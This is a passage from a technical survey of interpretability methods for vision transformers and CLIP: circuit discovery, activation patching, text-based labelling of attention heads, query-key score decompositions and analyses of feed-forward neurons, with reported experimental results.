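Redundancy probably explains only part of the variation. Similarity rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 photographs, so part of the variation comes from having too few images. The search is also greedy, so one early choice between two similar edges changes every later test. Running it in several orders on the same photographs would separate these causes, because only the order would vary. Until then, it makes sense to run the search several times and report how often each edge appears, as Żukowska and colleagues do.

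Some of their other results suggest that the circuits contain more than noise. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most resembled the circuits for other guns. Merging the circuits of two classes gave a circuit that could classify images of both without further training.

They also used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which a word written on the image makes the model predict that word. They found the circuit that carries the attack and, for each component in it, the average direction in which its output differs between images with and without the text. They then removed that direction from the component's output. With one large word on the image, the rate of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. They had set the strength of the intervention to cut this rate by about 90%, so the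 effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy on images without text fell from 57.0% to 55.8%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. When the text ran around the edge of the image, accuracy on images without text fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

A similar experiment used circuits for three kinds of gun to stop the model from matching harmless images with captions that contained words about danger. The error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. Removing directions at the same number of random edges lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on the right circuit.

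### Why gradient circuits can still be faithful

Vi-CD's results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose gradient-based feature circuits reached a faithfulness of 94.1% on a ViT-B, but the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

In Kim and colleagues' test, every module still reads the whole residual stream, whereas Vi-CD restricts what each module can read from each earlier module. An error in scoring one edge can therefore disconnect a module that a feature circuit would leave fully connected.

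The gradients also differ, since the 94.1% depends on the corrected gradient while EAP and EAP-IG use ordinary ones. Żukowska and colleagues did not test corrected gradients.

The metrics also measure faithfulness differently. The 94.1% is an average over circuits of all sizes, while Vi-CD's accuracy is reported separately for each size and counts an image as a failure whenever another class scores higher than the correct one. A gradient method could have a high average and still fail at the small sizes where Vi-CD does best.

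The search procedure may matter more than any of these. EAP scores every edge once in the full model. Each of two redundant edges has a small effect while the other is intact, so EAP may discard both. Vi-CD updates the circuit after each removal, so once it removes one of them, it keeps the other. Its advantage could come from testing edges in sequence rather than from actually patching activations.

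An experiment on one model could show why EAP does worse than Vi-CD. Using Vi-CD's graph, image pairs and accuracy measure, it would compare four methods: EAP with ordinary gradients, EAP with corrected gradients, a single round of real patches for each edge in the full model, and Vi-CD's sequential search. If corrected gradients came close to Vi-CD, the gradient rule would explain most of the gap. If the single round of real patches did as badly as EAP, the sequential search would explain it, and better gradients alone would not help. The single round would also measure each edge's real effect, giving a direct check on the gradient scores. Adding Syed and colleagues' method, which runs EAP and then sequential patching, would show how much of Vi-CD's computation can be avoided.

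### What a patch leaves open

Patching measures a module's effect for one particular replacement, and there are several possible reasons for finding little or no effect. Suppose a head always makes each image patch attend to its left-hand neighbour. Its queries and keys depend on position, so they are nearly the same in the photograph and its inpainted version. Patching them therefore has almost no effect, although the head could not work without them. The effect can also be small because later modules compensate for the change, or because the module matters greatly for a few photographs and not at all for the rest of the class.

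A large effect is easier to interpret, but it still does not show what the module computes. For example, the model that counts objects was run on one image with objects A and B and another with only A. Copying the middle-layer activation at A's token from the first run into the second changed the prediction from 1 to 2. A looks the same in both images, so its token must have received information about B through attention. That information might be the count itself, or only a sign that there is another object elsewhere, which a later layer adds to the total. The patch cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because it replaces the token's whole vector and does not show which part of it the later layers read.

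## Finding out what an attention head moves and why it attends where it does

Patching can show that a head in block 10 raises the zebra logit by 3, but not what the head moved or why it attended where it did. The first question requires evidence about the head's value–output side, and the second requires separate evidence about its query–key side. Attention maps are a poor substitute for either. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how strongly a head attends to the image and how much it contributes to the answer.

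### One term per layer, head and token

The value–output side is easier to study, because a head's output is a weighted sum once we take the attention weights as given. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this to decompose CLIP's image vector. CLIP places photographs and captions in one vector space and classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of sentences such as "An image of a zebra". We can therefore describe any vector in that space by finding sentences whose vectors point the same way.

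The image vector is the final class token multiplied by a matrix P. Since every module adds its output to the residual stream, the final class token equals its starting value plus everything that modules wrote to it:

$$P\,y_{\text{cls}} = P\,x^{(0)}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} c_{\ell,h,j} + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The attention terms follow from the formula for a single head:

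$$c_{\ell,h,j} = A^{\ell,h}_{\text{cls},j}\;P\,W_O^{\ell,h}\,W_V^{\ell,h}\,x_j^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $c_{\ell,h,j}$ is what head h in layer ℓ copies from token j to the class token, expressed in CLIP's shared image-text space. (Gandelsman and colleagues separately work out the adjustment needed for the layer normalisation before P.) CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so one photograph yields 98,688 such vectors. The dot product of one of them with the vector for "An image of a zebra" is the amount that head h adds directly, through token j, to the match between the photograph and that text.

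Summing the terms over tokens gives each head's total contribution. Summing them over heads and layers gives one contribution per token, which can be shown as a heatmap. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, these heatmaps had a mean overlap of 54.5% with the outlined areas, compared with 47.5% for the best of six earlier methods.

Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced groups of direct contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. Replacing those of all feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by only one to three points, and replacing those of every attention layer before the last four changed it little. They therefore studied only the 64 heads in the last four layers.

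### Labelling heads with text

Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, looks for sentences that describe how a head's contribution varies from image to image. It takes the head's contribution to each of many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences generated with ChatGPT. In each round, it picks the sentence along whose direction the contributions vary most, adds it to the head's list, and removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining sentences.

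The removal step keeps synonyms off the list. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28) and "round" at (0.6, 0.8). The variances along these directions are 2.00, 1.88 and 1.04, so "red" is chosen first. Removing its direction leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.28) and "round" at (0, 0.8), with variances of 0.04 and 0.32. "Round" is therefore chosen second, although "crimson" had a much higher variance before the removal.

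For some heads, the top descriptions share an obvious theme. These examples are from ViT-L/14, with layers counted from 0 to 23.

| Layer and head | Role assigned | Two of the top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch"; "An oval" |
| 22, 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter F" |
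| 22, 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| 23, 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "The number fifteen" |

The role is the researchers' summary of the list, and it can hide differences between the descriptions. The "counting" head's descriptions include both groups of objects and written numbers, so the head may be doing two quite different things, counting objects and reading numerals.

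To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies along its descriptions and replaced the rest of the image vector with its average. With 60 descriptions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it looks, because a head in this model has values with 64 entries. It can write in at most 64 independent directions, so 60 directions leave out very little whatever their labels are. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both common words and random directions at every set size from 10 to 60.

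The labels also helped to reduce errors on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water and land. Models often misclassify birds whose background does not match. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads that describe places and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so some of the gain does not depend on the labels. In the smaller ViT-B/16, accuracy was 57.5% after replacing the place heads' contributions and 52.3% after replacing those of random heads.

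Many heads have no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the pool of sentences may lack the right descriptions, that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination with others, or that some may have no coherent role.

### Other models, and directions inside a head

Most vision transformers have no matching text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) therefore uses a learned linear map to translate each module's contribution into CLIP's space. The paper proves that a set of such maps preserves the relative sizes of features, within and between modules, only if every map is a rotation or reflection times a common scale, so training penalises maps that depart from this form. A program finds the contributions by tracing the model's computation backwards, which lets the method work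 on designs with unusual kinds of attention.

DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, can be used to check the translation into CLIP's space. Its own classifier provides a vector for each class, so TEXTSPAN can describe a module either directly or after translation. On average, the two descriptions shared 18.5% of a module's top ten class names, compared with 8% when the translation used one shared map. The labels after translation are therefore rough, though some mismatches are between similar classes.

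Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that in models trained on ImageNet, many heads and feed-forward layers encode the same property. Accuracy in these models falls gradually as one replaces the outputs of the last layers with their averages, one layer after another. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy collapses after this is done to the last few layers. The researchers therefore score every module on every property rather than giving each head a fixed label.

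Later work has refined the labels. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) gives each CLIP head a concept consistency score, which measures how well the head's TEXTSPAN descriptions match its assigned concept. According to the literature review in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Basile and colleagues (2025) started from the geometry of head outputs and also found letter-reading heads in late layers. The agreement between the two methods makes this finding more credible, and such heads are a plausible cause when writing on an object misleads CLIP.

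Other studies look for units smaller than a head. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that CLIP has far fewer heads than concepts, so each head must encode several. It splits the image vector of a convolutional version of CLIP into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head, and finds that a small set of these pairs is very important.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, need no images at all. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple one-directional maps, to the product of a head's value and output matrices:

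$$W_O W_V = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\, w_m r_m^{\top}.$$

Each term has a direction $r_m$ that the head reads, a direction $w_m$ that it writes, and a strength $\sigma_m$. If a token contains $r_m$ with strength 2 and receives an attention weight of 0.5, the head writes $2 \times 0.5 \times \sigma_m w_m = \sigma_m w_m$. Gentile and colleagues describe each writing direction as a mixture of a few concepts from a large vocabulary. In ViT-L/14, the strongest direction of one head in the last layer corresponds to shades of red, and a direction in layer 20 corresponds to pairs of things, such as "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

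A language model rated these mixtures as coherent, but the method chooses concepts partly for their similarity to those already in the mixture, so the selection itself partly accounts for the high ratings. An edit to the vision model gives stronger evidence. Setting the strengths of background-related directions to zero raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads chosen with TEXTSPAN gave 68.0%, and removing random directions gave 45.1%. A similar edit against violent and sexual content had almost no effect. Given an unsafe image, the edited model found the matching safe caption 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%, while a version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 62.3%.

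Edits to values also worked best in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which tried to make vision transformers rely less on misleading cues. Changing them in every block helped most, whereas interventions involving queries, keys and the feed-forward layer reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that changing a layer's values does not change its attention weights.

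### What a direct effect misses

All of these labels describe a head's direct effect on the output. Suppose a head in block 5 writes "striped" to the class token, and a head in block 10 uses that information to attend to the animal's neck. The first head's direct effect may be zero even though the prediction depends on it. ViT-L/14 has 384 heads, and the analysis by Gandelsman and colleagues leaves out 320 of them because their direct effect is small. The decomposition does not show whether those heads work through later modules or do not matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe how to add terms for one module acting through another, but leave this to future work.

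The decomposition also doesn't trace a head's input back to the pixels. The vector $x_j$ that a head in layer 22 reads belongs to patch j, but 22 rounds of attention have added information from the rest of the image. A heatmap of $c_{\ell,h,j}$ therefore shows which token the head read, though the evidence in the pixels may be in other patches.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that the patches where a sparse autoencoder feature fires most strongly can differ from the patches that cause it to fire. People usually name a feature by looking only at where it fires most strongly. The paper's method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), takes the feature's activation at one token, runs a backward pass with AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through the softmax, and ranks the image patches by their contribution. In one photograph, a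 "despair" feature fires most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but CaFE traces the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

The test of the rankings starts with a blank image and adds patches, highest-ranked first. The feature's activation recovered much faster with CaFE's ranking than with the patches on which the feature fires. AttnLRP also did better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by hiding many combinations of patches. This insertion test justifies the word "causal" in the method's name, since the ranking itself is only an attribution. The test has the usual weakness that a few patches on a blank canvas do not resemble a photograph.

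Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14% of them fired in places that did not match their causes. Before layer 9, the only such features were ones that fire on the class token. With 100 features, the true share at layer 22 could easily be 8% or 20%, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. A head that seems to copy from the floor may therefore be reading tokens at floor positions that carry information from elsewhere in the picture. Painting over the pills would show whether this is happening.

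### Position and content in the attention scores

*AttentionViz* (2023), an early tool for studying queries and keys, plots both in one shared space. The plots reveal vision transformer heads that group patches by hue or brightness, but the plots do not show whether tokens match by position or by content.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, from January 2026, separates the two by calculation. It first splits each token into three parts:

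$$x_j = \mu + p_j + c_j.$$

The vector μ is the average over all images and positions in that layer, $p_j$ is the average at grid position j minus μ, and the remainder $c_j$ is the content of this image. The split doesn't fully separate position from content, because content that is common at one position affects the average there. For example, if photographs often show sky at the top, "sky" becomes part of the position vector for the top row.

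The next step is to apply singular value decomposition to the matrix that compares queries with keys. If tokens are rows, so that a query is $xW_Q$ and a key is $xW_K$, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\, x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\,(x_i \cdot u_m)(x_j \cdot v_m).$$

Each term of the sum is a mode. Mode $m$ contributes when the attending token contains $u_m$ and the other token contains $v_m$. Because each token has three parts, each mode's contribution splits into nine products. Merging pairs that differ only in order, such as position–content and content–position, leaves six kinds.

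Suppose a zebra's left ear attends to its right ear, and one mode has σ = 2. The left ear's alignment with u is 0.5 from position and 1.5 from content, and the right ear's alignment with v is 0.2 from position and 2.0 from content. Before the division by 8, the mode adds 2 × 2.0 × 2.2 = 8.8 to the score. Of this, 6.0 comes from the content of both ears, 2.0 from the left ear's position and the right ear's content, 0.6 from the left ear's content and the right ear's position, and 0.2 from the positions of both ears. This head would mostly be matching ears with ears.

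The study measures each product by its energy, the sum of its squared values over pairs of tokens. Squaring increases the largest term's share, so in the example content–content makes up 68% of the score but 89% of the energy.

The study applied the method to 5,000 ImageNet images in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in a version of DINOv2 with four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. In both models, content–content and content–position products account for most of the energy, especially in deeper layers. The content–position share is larger in DINOv2 in every layer. The study plots these shares but does not list percentages.

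DINOv2 also spreads its energy over many modes, while the supervised ViT-B/16 concentrates it in a few. Most modes lean clearly towards position, content or the layer average. DINOv2's position vectors keep the layout of the grid at every depth, but those of ViT-B/16 shrink almost to a line by layer 5. Explanations such as "attend to the patch three places to the right" are therefore probably less useful for late heads of ViT-B/16 than for those of DINOv2.

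The plots of mode specialisation may be misleading. In its appendix, the study normalises energies within each kind of product, so that the shares of all modes in a head sum to one for each kind. If the plots use these values, as the description suggests, a mode can look like a position specialist because it holds most of the head's small position energy, even though content contributes more to its scores.

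The energies also describe scores before the softmax, and the softmax responds only to differences between scores in the same row. A product that involves the average token on the key side adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it counts as energy but has no effect on attention. Large negative scores can also add a lot of energy while barely affecting attention. Suppose a token gives three others scores of 8, 0 and −8. Changing the −8 to 0 halves the sum of the squares but lowers the weight on the first of the three only from 0.9997 to 0.9993.

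The study's only test is a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a token's grid position. On whole tokens, its accuracy is almost perfect in early layers and about 20% in the last layer, compared with less than 1% for guessing. On the content part, it does no better than guessing. This is expected because the content part averages zero at every position by definition, and the best linear classifier for such data is one that guesses, assuming the averages come from the same images. The probe therefore confirms that the subtraction was done correctly, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the modes. Testing that would require removing a mode from the scores, recomputing the softmax, and checking whether attention changes as the mode's label predicts.

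### Redirecting a head

*Objects as Addresses* (November 2026) includes a test of this kind, on how attention distinguishes two individuals of the same category, such as two zebras. Nearby patches usually belong to the same animal, so proximity alone separates same-animal pairs of patches from different-animal pairs with an area under the curve of 0.79. The study therefore compares the two kinds of pairs at exactly the same distance and direction, where proximity does no better than chance.

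In all eight vision transformers, comparing queries, keys or attention distinguished individuals better than comparing values or residual stream vectors. The best query–key comparison scored between 0.62 and 0.81, depending on the model, and the residual stream scored between 0.55 and 0.63. The values of the same heads were better for distinguishing categories. One head can therefore attend based on which individual zebra is shown and copy the information that it is a zebra.

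The study then examines where patches attend, using "address" for the average position of a patch's attention. Patches on one object tend to share an address even when they look different, and in DINOv2 the addresses of body parts predict whether they belong to the same person with an area under the curve of 0.935. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra onto one background, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address but barely changed the other's.

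To explain the addresses, the study analyses one DINOv2 head in layer 10. It averages the head's keys at each grid position and finds that a quadratic function of row r and column c captures 91% of the variation between positions. A query that meets such keys produces a smooth map of scores:

$$F_i(r,c) = \theta_1 r^2 + \theta_2 c^2 + \theta_3\,rc + \theta_4 r + \theta_5 c.$$

The five coefficients, called the spatial request, come from the query of patch i. Along the rows alone, a request of 2r − 2r² peaks at r = 0.5. Changing the 2r to −2r moves the peak to −0.5, so the head should attend to a different part of the image. Editing this component of the query redirected the head's attention towards another individual in DINOv2 and most of the other models.

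This result is stronger evidence of why the head attends where it does than a share of energy, because the researchers changed the quantity in their explanation and the attention changed with it. In the factor decomposition, the request is a product of content and position, since the query depends on the image and the key pattern depends on the grid. That fits DINOv2's larger share of content–position energy. However, the request only partly predicts the address, because image-specific details in the keys also affect the scores. In the supervised model, no head stood out as sensitive to individuals, so the finding may not apply to the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16.

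### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

A spatial request explains attention by location. To explain attention by content, one can write both tokens as sums of sparse autoencoder features. Researchers at Anthropic did this for a language model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score is linear in the attending token and linear in the token it attends to. If feature f has activation $a_f(i)$ at token i and direction $d_f$, the score is

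$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; d_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms with the bias and the error},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of a head. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read off which pairs of features made the head attend. The product of directions and matrices depends only on the weights. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, it gives the potential of each pair before the model has seen any input.

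In their best example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A graph with frozen attention has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why the heads attended to it. The pairs of features show that the responsible heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted typical aunt names instead of "Sally".

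This effect required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of the other heads was held fixed. Other heads seem to compensate when one stops attending, so a test on a single head can fail even if the explanation is right.

The largest terms in an attention score can fail to explain why a head prefers one token to another. Suppose a zebra's left ear gives the right ear a score of 7 and the neck a score of 5. A match between "animal" features contributes 5 to both scores, so it is the largest term but doesn't explain the preference. A match between "ear" features adds 2 to the right ear's score only, which makes its attention weight e² ≈ 7.4 times the neck's. The difference between the two scores is also a sum over pairs of features, so decomposing it isolates the "ear" match. Kamath and colleagues name competition between tokens as a limit of their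 method, and finding the features that keep a head away from a token still takes manual inspection.

Another solution is to measure a feature's effect after the softmax. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) removes one feature from the input to the queries, keeps the keys fixed, and measures how much the attention pattern changes. The same can be done for the keys.

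Attention scores can also be split into units other than features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents and writes each score as a sum over pairs of these. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small subspaces of queries and keys that correspond to one property, and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained. When two subspaces overlap, the calculation assigns the shared part to whichever one it removes first, so the order affects the result.

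All of this work is on language models. The closest work on images is *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which builds graphs for Gemma-3, a model whose image tokens can all attend to each other. Those graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they do not explain why heads attend where they do. Building the graph for one simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on a high-end GPU.

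Splitting attention scores into feature pairs should be practical for a vision transformer. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and used gradients to score edges between adjacent layers. The residual replacement model works the same way. With 32 active features per token, one attention score has 1,024 feature pairs, and the class token's attention in one head of ViT-B/16 has about 200,000. Position may be easier to include than in many language models, because ViT-B/16 adds it to the residual stream at the start. Many language models apply it inside the attention layer, so residual stream features do not capture it. The main obstacle may be the autoencoder's error, which enters both the query and the key.

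### Making heads simpler by training

One can also train a model whose heads have less to explain. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* puts a noisy channel after each of the 36 heads of a ViT-Tiny and charges the model for the information that it sends. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

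Δ is the update a head would otherwise write, z is the noisy message that replaces it, and the KL divergence is an upper limit on the information in the message. A larger β penalizes communication more heavily.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model without attention reached 69.2% accuracy and an ordinary ViT-Tiny reached 78.2%. Allowing attention roughly one nat (1.44 bits) of information for every ten patches raised accuracy one to two points above the model without attention. At β = 10, only one head was active, and it sent less than half a nat to 99% of patches. As β decreased, more heads became active, with four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01.

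The single active head at β = 10 seems to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. When one patch was copied to 4, 16 or 64 other places in an image, the head's message shifted further with more copies, and its attention map highlighted the copies. The same intervention therefore tested both what the head moves and where it attends. Models trained from three different random starts each had a head of this kind. Copying patches had no systematic effect on a different head in the β = 4 model, so the result is specific to heads that detect repetition.

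The drawback is that the explanation applies to a model trained under an unusual constraint. At the strictest setting, about nine points separate it from an ordinary model. Heads with somewhat similar messages reappear at β = 4 and β = 1, but the study does not cover whether they exist in standard vision transformers. The copy-and-paste test needs no bottleneck, so anyone can try it on the heads of ViT-B/16.

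### What a full account of one head must contain

An explanation of the head that raises the zebra logit has to start with a rule for why it attends to some patches more than others. "The class token attends to stripes" is not enough if every patch on the animal matches the query equally well. The rule should state what the query and the key each contribute to the preference. If position also affects attention, the explanation should give its contribution separately from that of content.

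The account must then cover what the head reads from those patches and what it writes. The singular directions of $W_OW_V$ cover everything the head could copy, so the account has to identify the ones active on zebra photographs. It should also trace the copied information back to pixels, since the token on the neck may carry evidence from the legs.

What a head moves and why it attends where it does have to be established separately, because they can involve different features. For example, a head might attend to the neck because of its stripes but copy information about its colour. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) assumes in its analysis that the features that matter for a head's output also determine its attention score, but acknowledges that this need not hold.

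The next step is to find which parts of the model use the head's output. A head in the last block can affect the logits only directly or through the feed-forward layer of the same block. For a head in block 10, the account has to identify the later heads and feed-forward layers that read the direction it writes, or show that none do.

To show how much these statements leave out, the account needs to report the share of the score difference that the named features explain, the share of the output along the named directions, and the size of the autoencoder's error in both. It also needs to specify the range of images it covers. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the given prompt and do not expect that to be its only role. A head that copies stripes on zebra photographs may well do something else on photographs of freight cars.

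## Finding out what a feed-forward layer computes

Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP lost only one to three percentage points of ImageNet accuracy when they replaced the direct contributions of all its feed-forward layers with averages. This is puzzling because these layers hold most of the model's weights.

Part of the answer is that the decomposition counts only what a feed-forward layer writes to the class token as its direct contribution. Each layer also writes to the patch tokens, and later attention heads can copy that information to the class token. The ablation leaves this route intact.

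### Effects that pass through later attention

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route for single neurons. A neuron's second-order effect is the part of its output that a later attention head copies to the class token and that then goes straight to the image vector. If the neuron sits in layer ℓ, fires with activation $p_j$ at token j and writes along the fixed vector $w_n$, the effect is

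$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\big(p_j\,A^{\ell',h}_{\text{cls},j}\big)\;P\,W_O^{\ell',h}W_V^{\ell',h}\,w_n.$$

The bracket depends on the image, and everything after it depends only on the model's weights. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on one patch of a zebra's flank and 2 on the next, and a later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The head adds 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 times a fixed vector to the image vector. We can compare this fixed vector with sentences, just as we can with a head's output.

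To see how much these effects matter, the researchers took OpenAI's ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one layer with their averages over about 5,000 images. Counting layers from 0 to 11, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. The late feed-forward layers therefore influence the prediction, mostly by producing information that the last attention layers copy. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

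Each neuron has a sizeable second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing its effect on the other images with the average hardly changed accuracy. Approximating each neuron's effects as multiples of a single direction, plus a constant, also reduced accuracy very little.

In layer 9, averaging the second-order effects left an accuracy of 29.6%, while averaging the neurons' activations in the running model, so that later layers could react, left 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, in which other neurons that encode the same concept make up for the missing ones. The first figure comes from subtracting terms from the output while every later attention weight stays fixed, so it shows how much information takes the second-order route. The second shows how much accuracy falls when the model loses the layer's image-specific output, so it is the better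 guide to how far the prediction depends on the layer.

The single direction also makes it possible to label neurons. The researchers wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of up to 128 text vectors, chosen from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 generated image descriptions. The labels for one neuron in layer 9 included "yacht", "cabriolet" and "Photo that features a stretch limousine", and images of cars and boats produced its largest effects. Many neurons mixed concepts like this.

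If the labels are right, they should help construct images that CLIP misclassifies. For a pair such as dog and deer, the researchers picked the 100 neurons that most affect the choice between the two and collected the words on their lists. They then had a language model write descriptions of dogs surrounded by the things those words name, and an image generator draw them. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such pictures as deer. The average was 0.3 with words from random neurons and 3.3 with words chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. On four other pairs the success rate was 5 to 8 in 100, and for birds mistaken for frogs the gap to the similar-words baseline (8.0 against 5.0) was within the spread between runs. The labels do carry information about what the neurons write, but the dog–deer result is much stronger than the others.

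The method follows a neuron's output through the values of later heads. It deliberately ignores the neuron's influence on later neurons and on the heads' queries and keys, so it misses neurons that work by changing where a head attends. Early feed-forward layers have small second-order effects, so if they matter, it must be through longer chains.

### Keys that detect, values that write

Labelling what a neuron writes doesn't explain what makes it fire. An older description of feed-forward layers, developed for language models, covers both. It treats the layer as a memory made of key-value pairs, one per neuron. A neuron's key is its row of $W_{\text{in}}$, and its value is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The better the key matches the token, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. These keys and values are unrelated to those of an attention head. For example, a key might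 match tokens that contain "striped" and "four legs", and its value might point in the direction of "zebra".

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) tested this reading on seven vision transformers trained to classify images. Each model's final linear layer has a weight matrix with one row per class. They applied this matrix to the final class token and to other vectors of the same width, including the value vectors of every layer.

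For each class, their class–value agreement score finds the value vector in a layer that is closest in direction to the class vector. In deeper blocks, the scores were well above those of an untrained model, and the highest scores were greater in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Some feed-forward neurons therefore write vectors that almost exactly match the directions the classifier uses to score classes.

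A second score, key–value agreement, measures whether the values of each token's five most active neurons favour the correct class. In feed-forward layers, this score peaked in the blocks just before the last. In most of the models, it was higher there on images that the model classified correctly. In the same blocks, the class that the whole layer favoured matched that of one of the five most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases, so a few neurons often determine the layer's output.

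The position of the peak fits the second-order results in CLIP. The last feed-forward layer cannot affect the prediction through the patch tokens. The feed-forward layer in the block before it is the last that can usefully add information about "zebra" to a patch token, because the final attention layer can still move that information to the class token. One of the seven models averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, and in that model the last feed-forward layer had the most influence on the tokens' predictions.

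What feed-forward layers detect also depends on attention. In ViT-B/32, 60.7% of patch tokens ended up favouring the correct class. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the figure dropped to 0.12%.

They left the keys uninterpreted. In a language model, one can compare a key with the vocabulary, but a vision transformer has no such ready-made list, because its tokens begin as pixels and soon become something else. Their scores are also correlations, since they did not switch neurons off or change the neurons' outputs. A neuron whose value feeds a later head's keys rather than the classifier would score close to zero, however much the model relied on it.

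### Neurons or learned features

The key–value reading treats neurons as the basic units. Many researchers prefer sparse autoencoder features because single neurons often mix concepts, as in the example of yachts and limousines. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests how much these features help, using five language models and a standard set of benchmarks. The table gives some results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how well single units predict properties such as sentiment. Absorption measures how much one simple concept is split across several units, so lower is better.

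| Units | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.699 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder features | 0.637 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| Neurons | 1 by definition | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.160 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Untrained model | 1 by definition | 0.798 | 0.007 |

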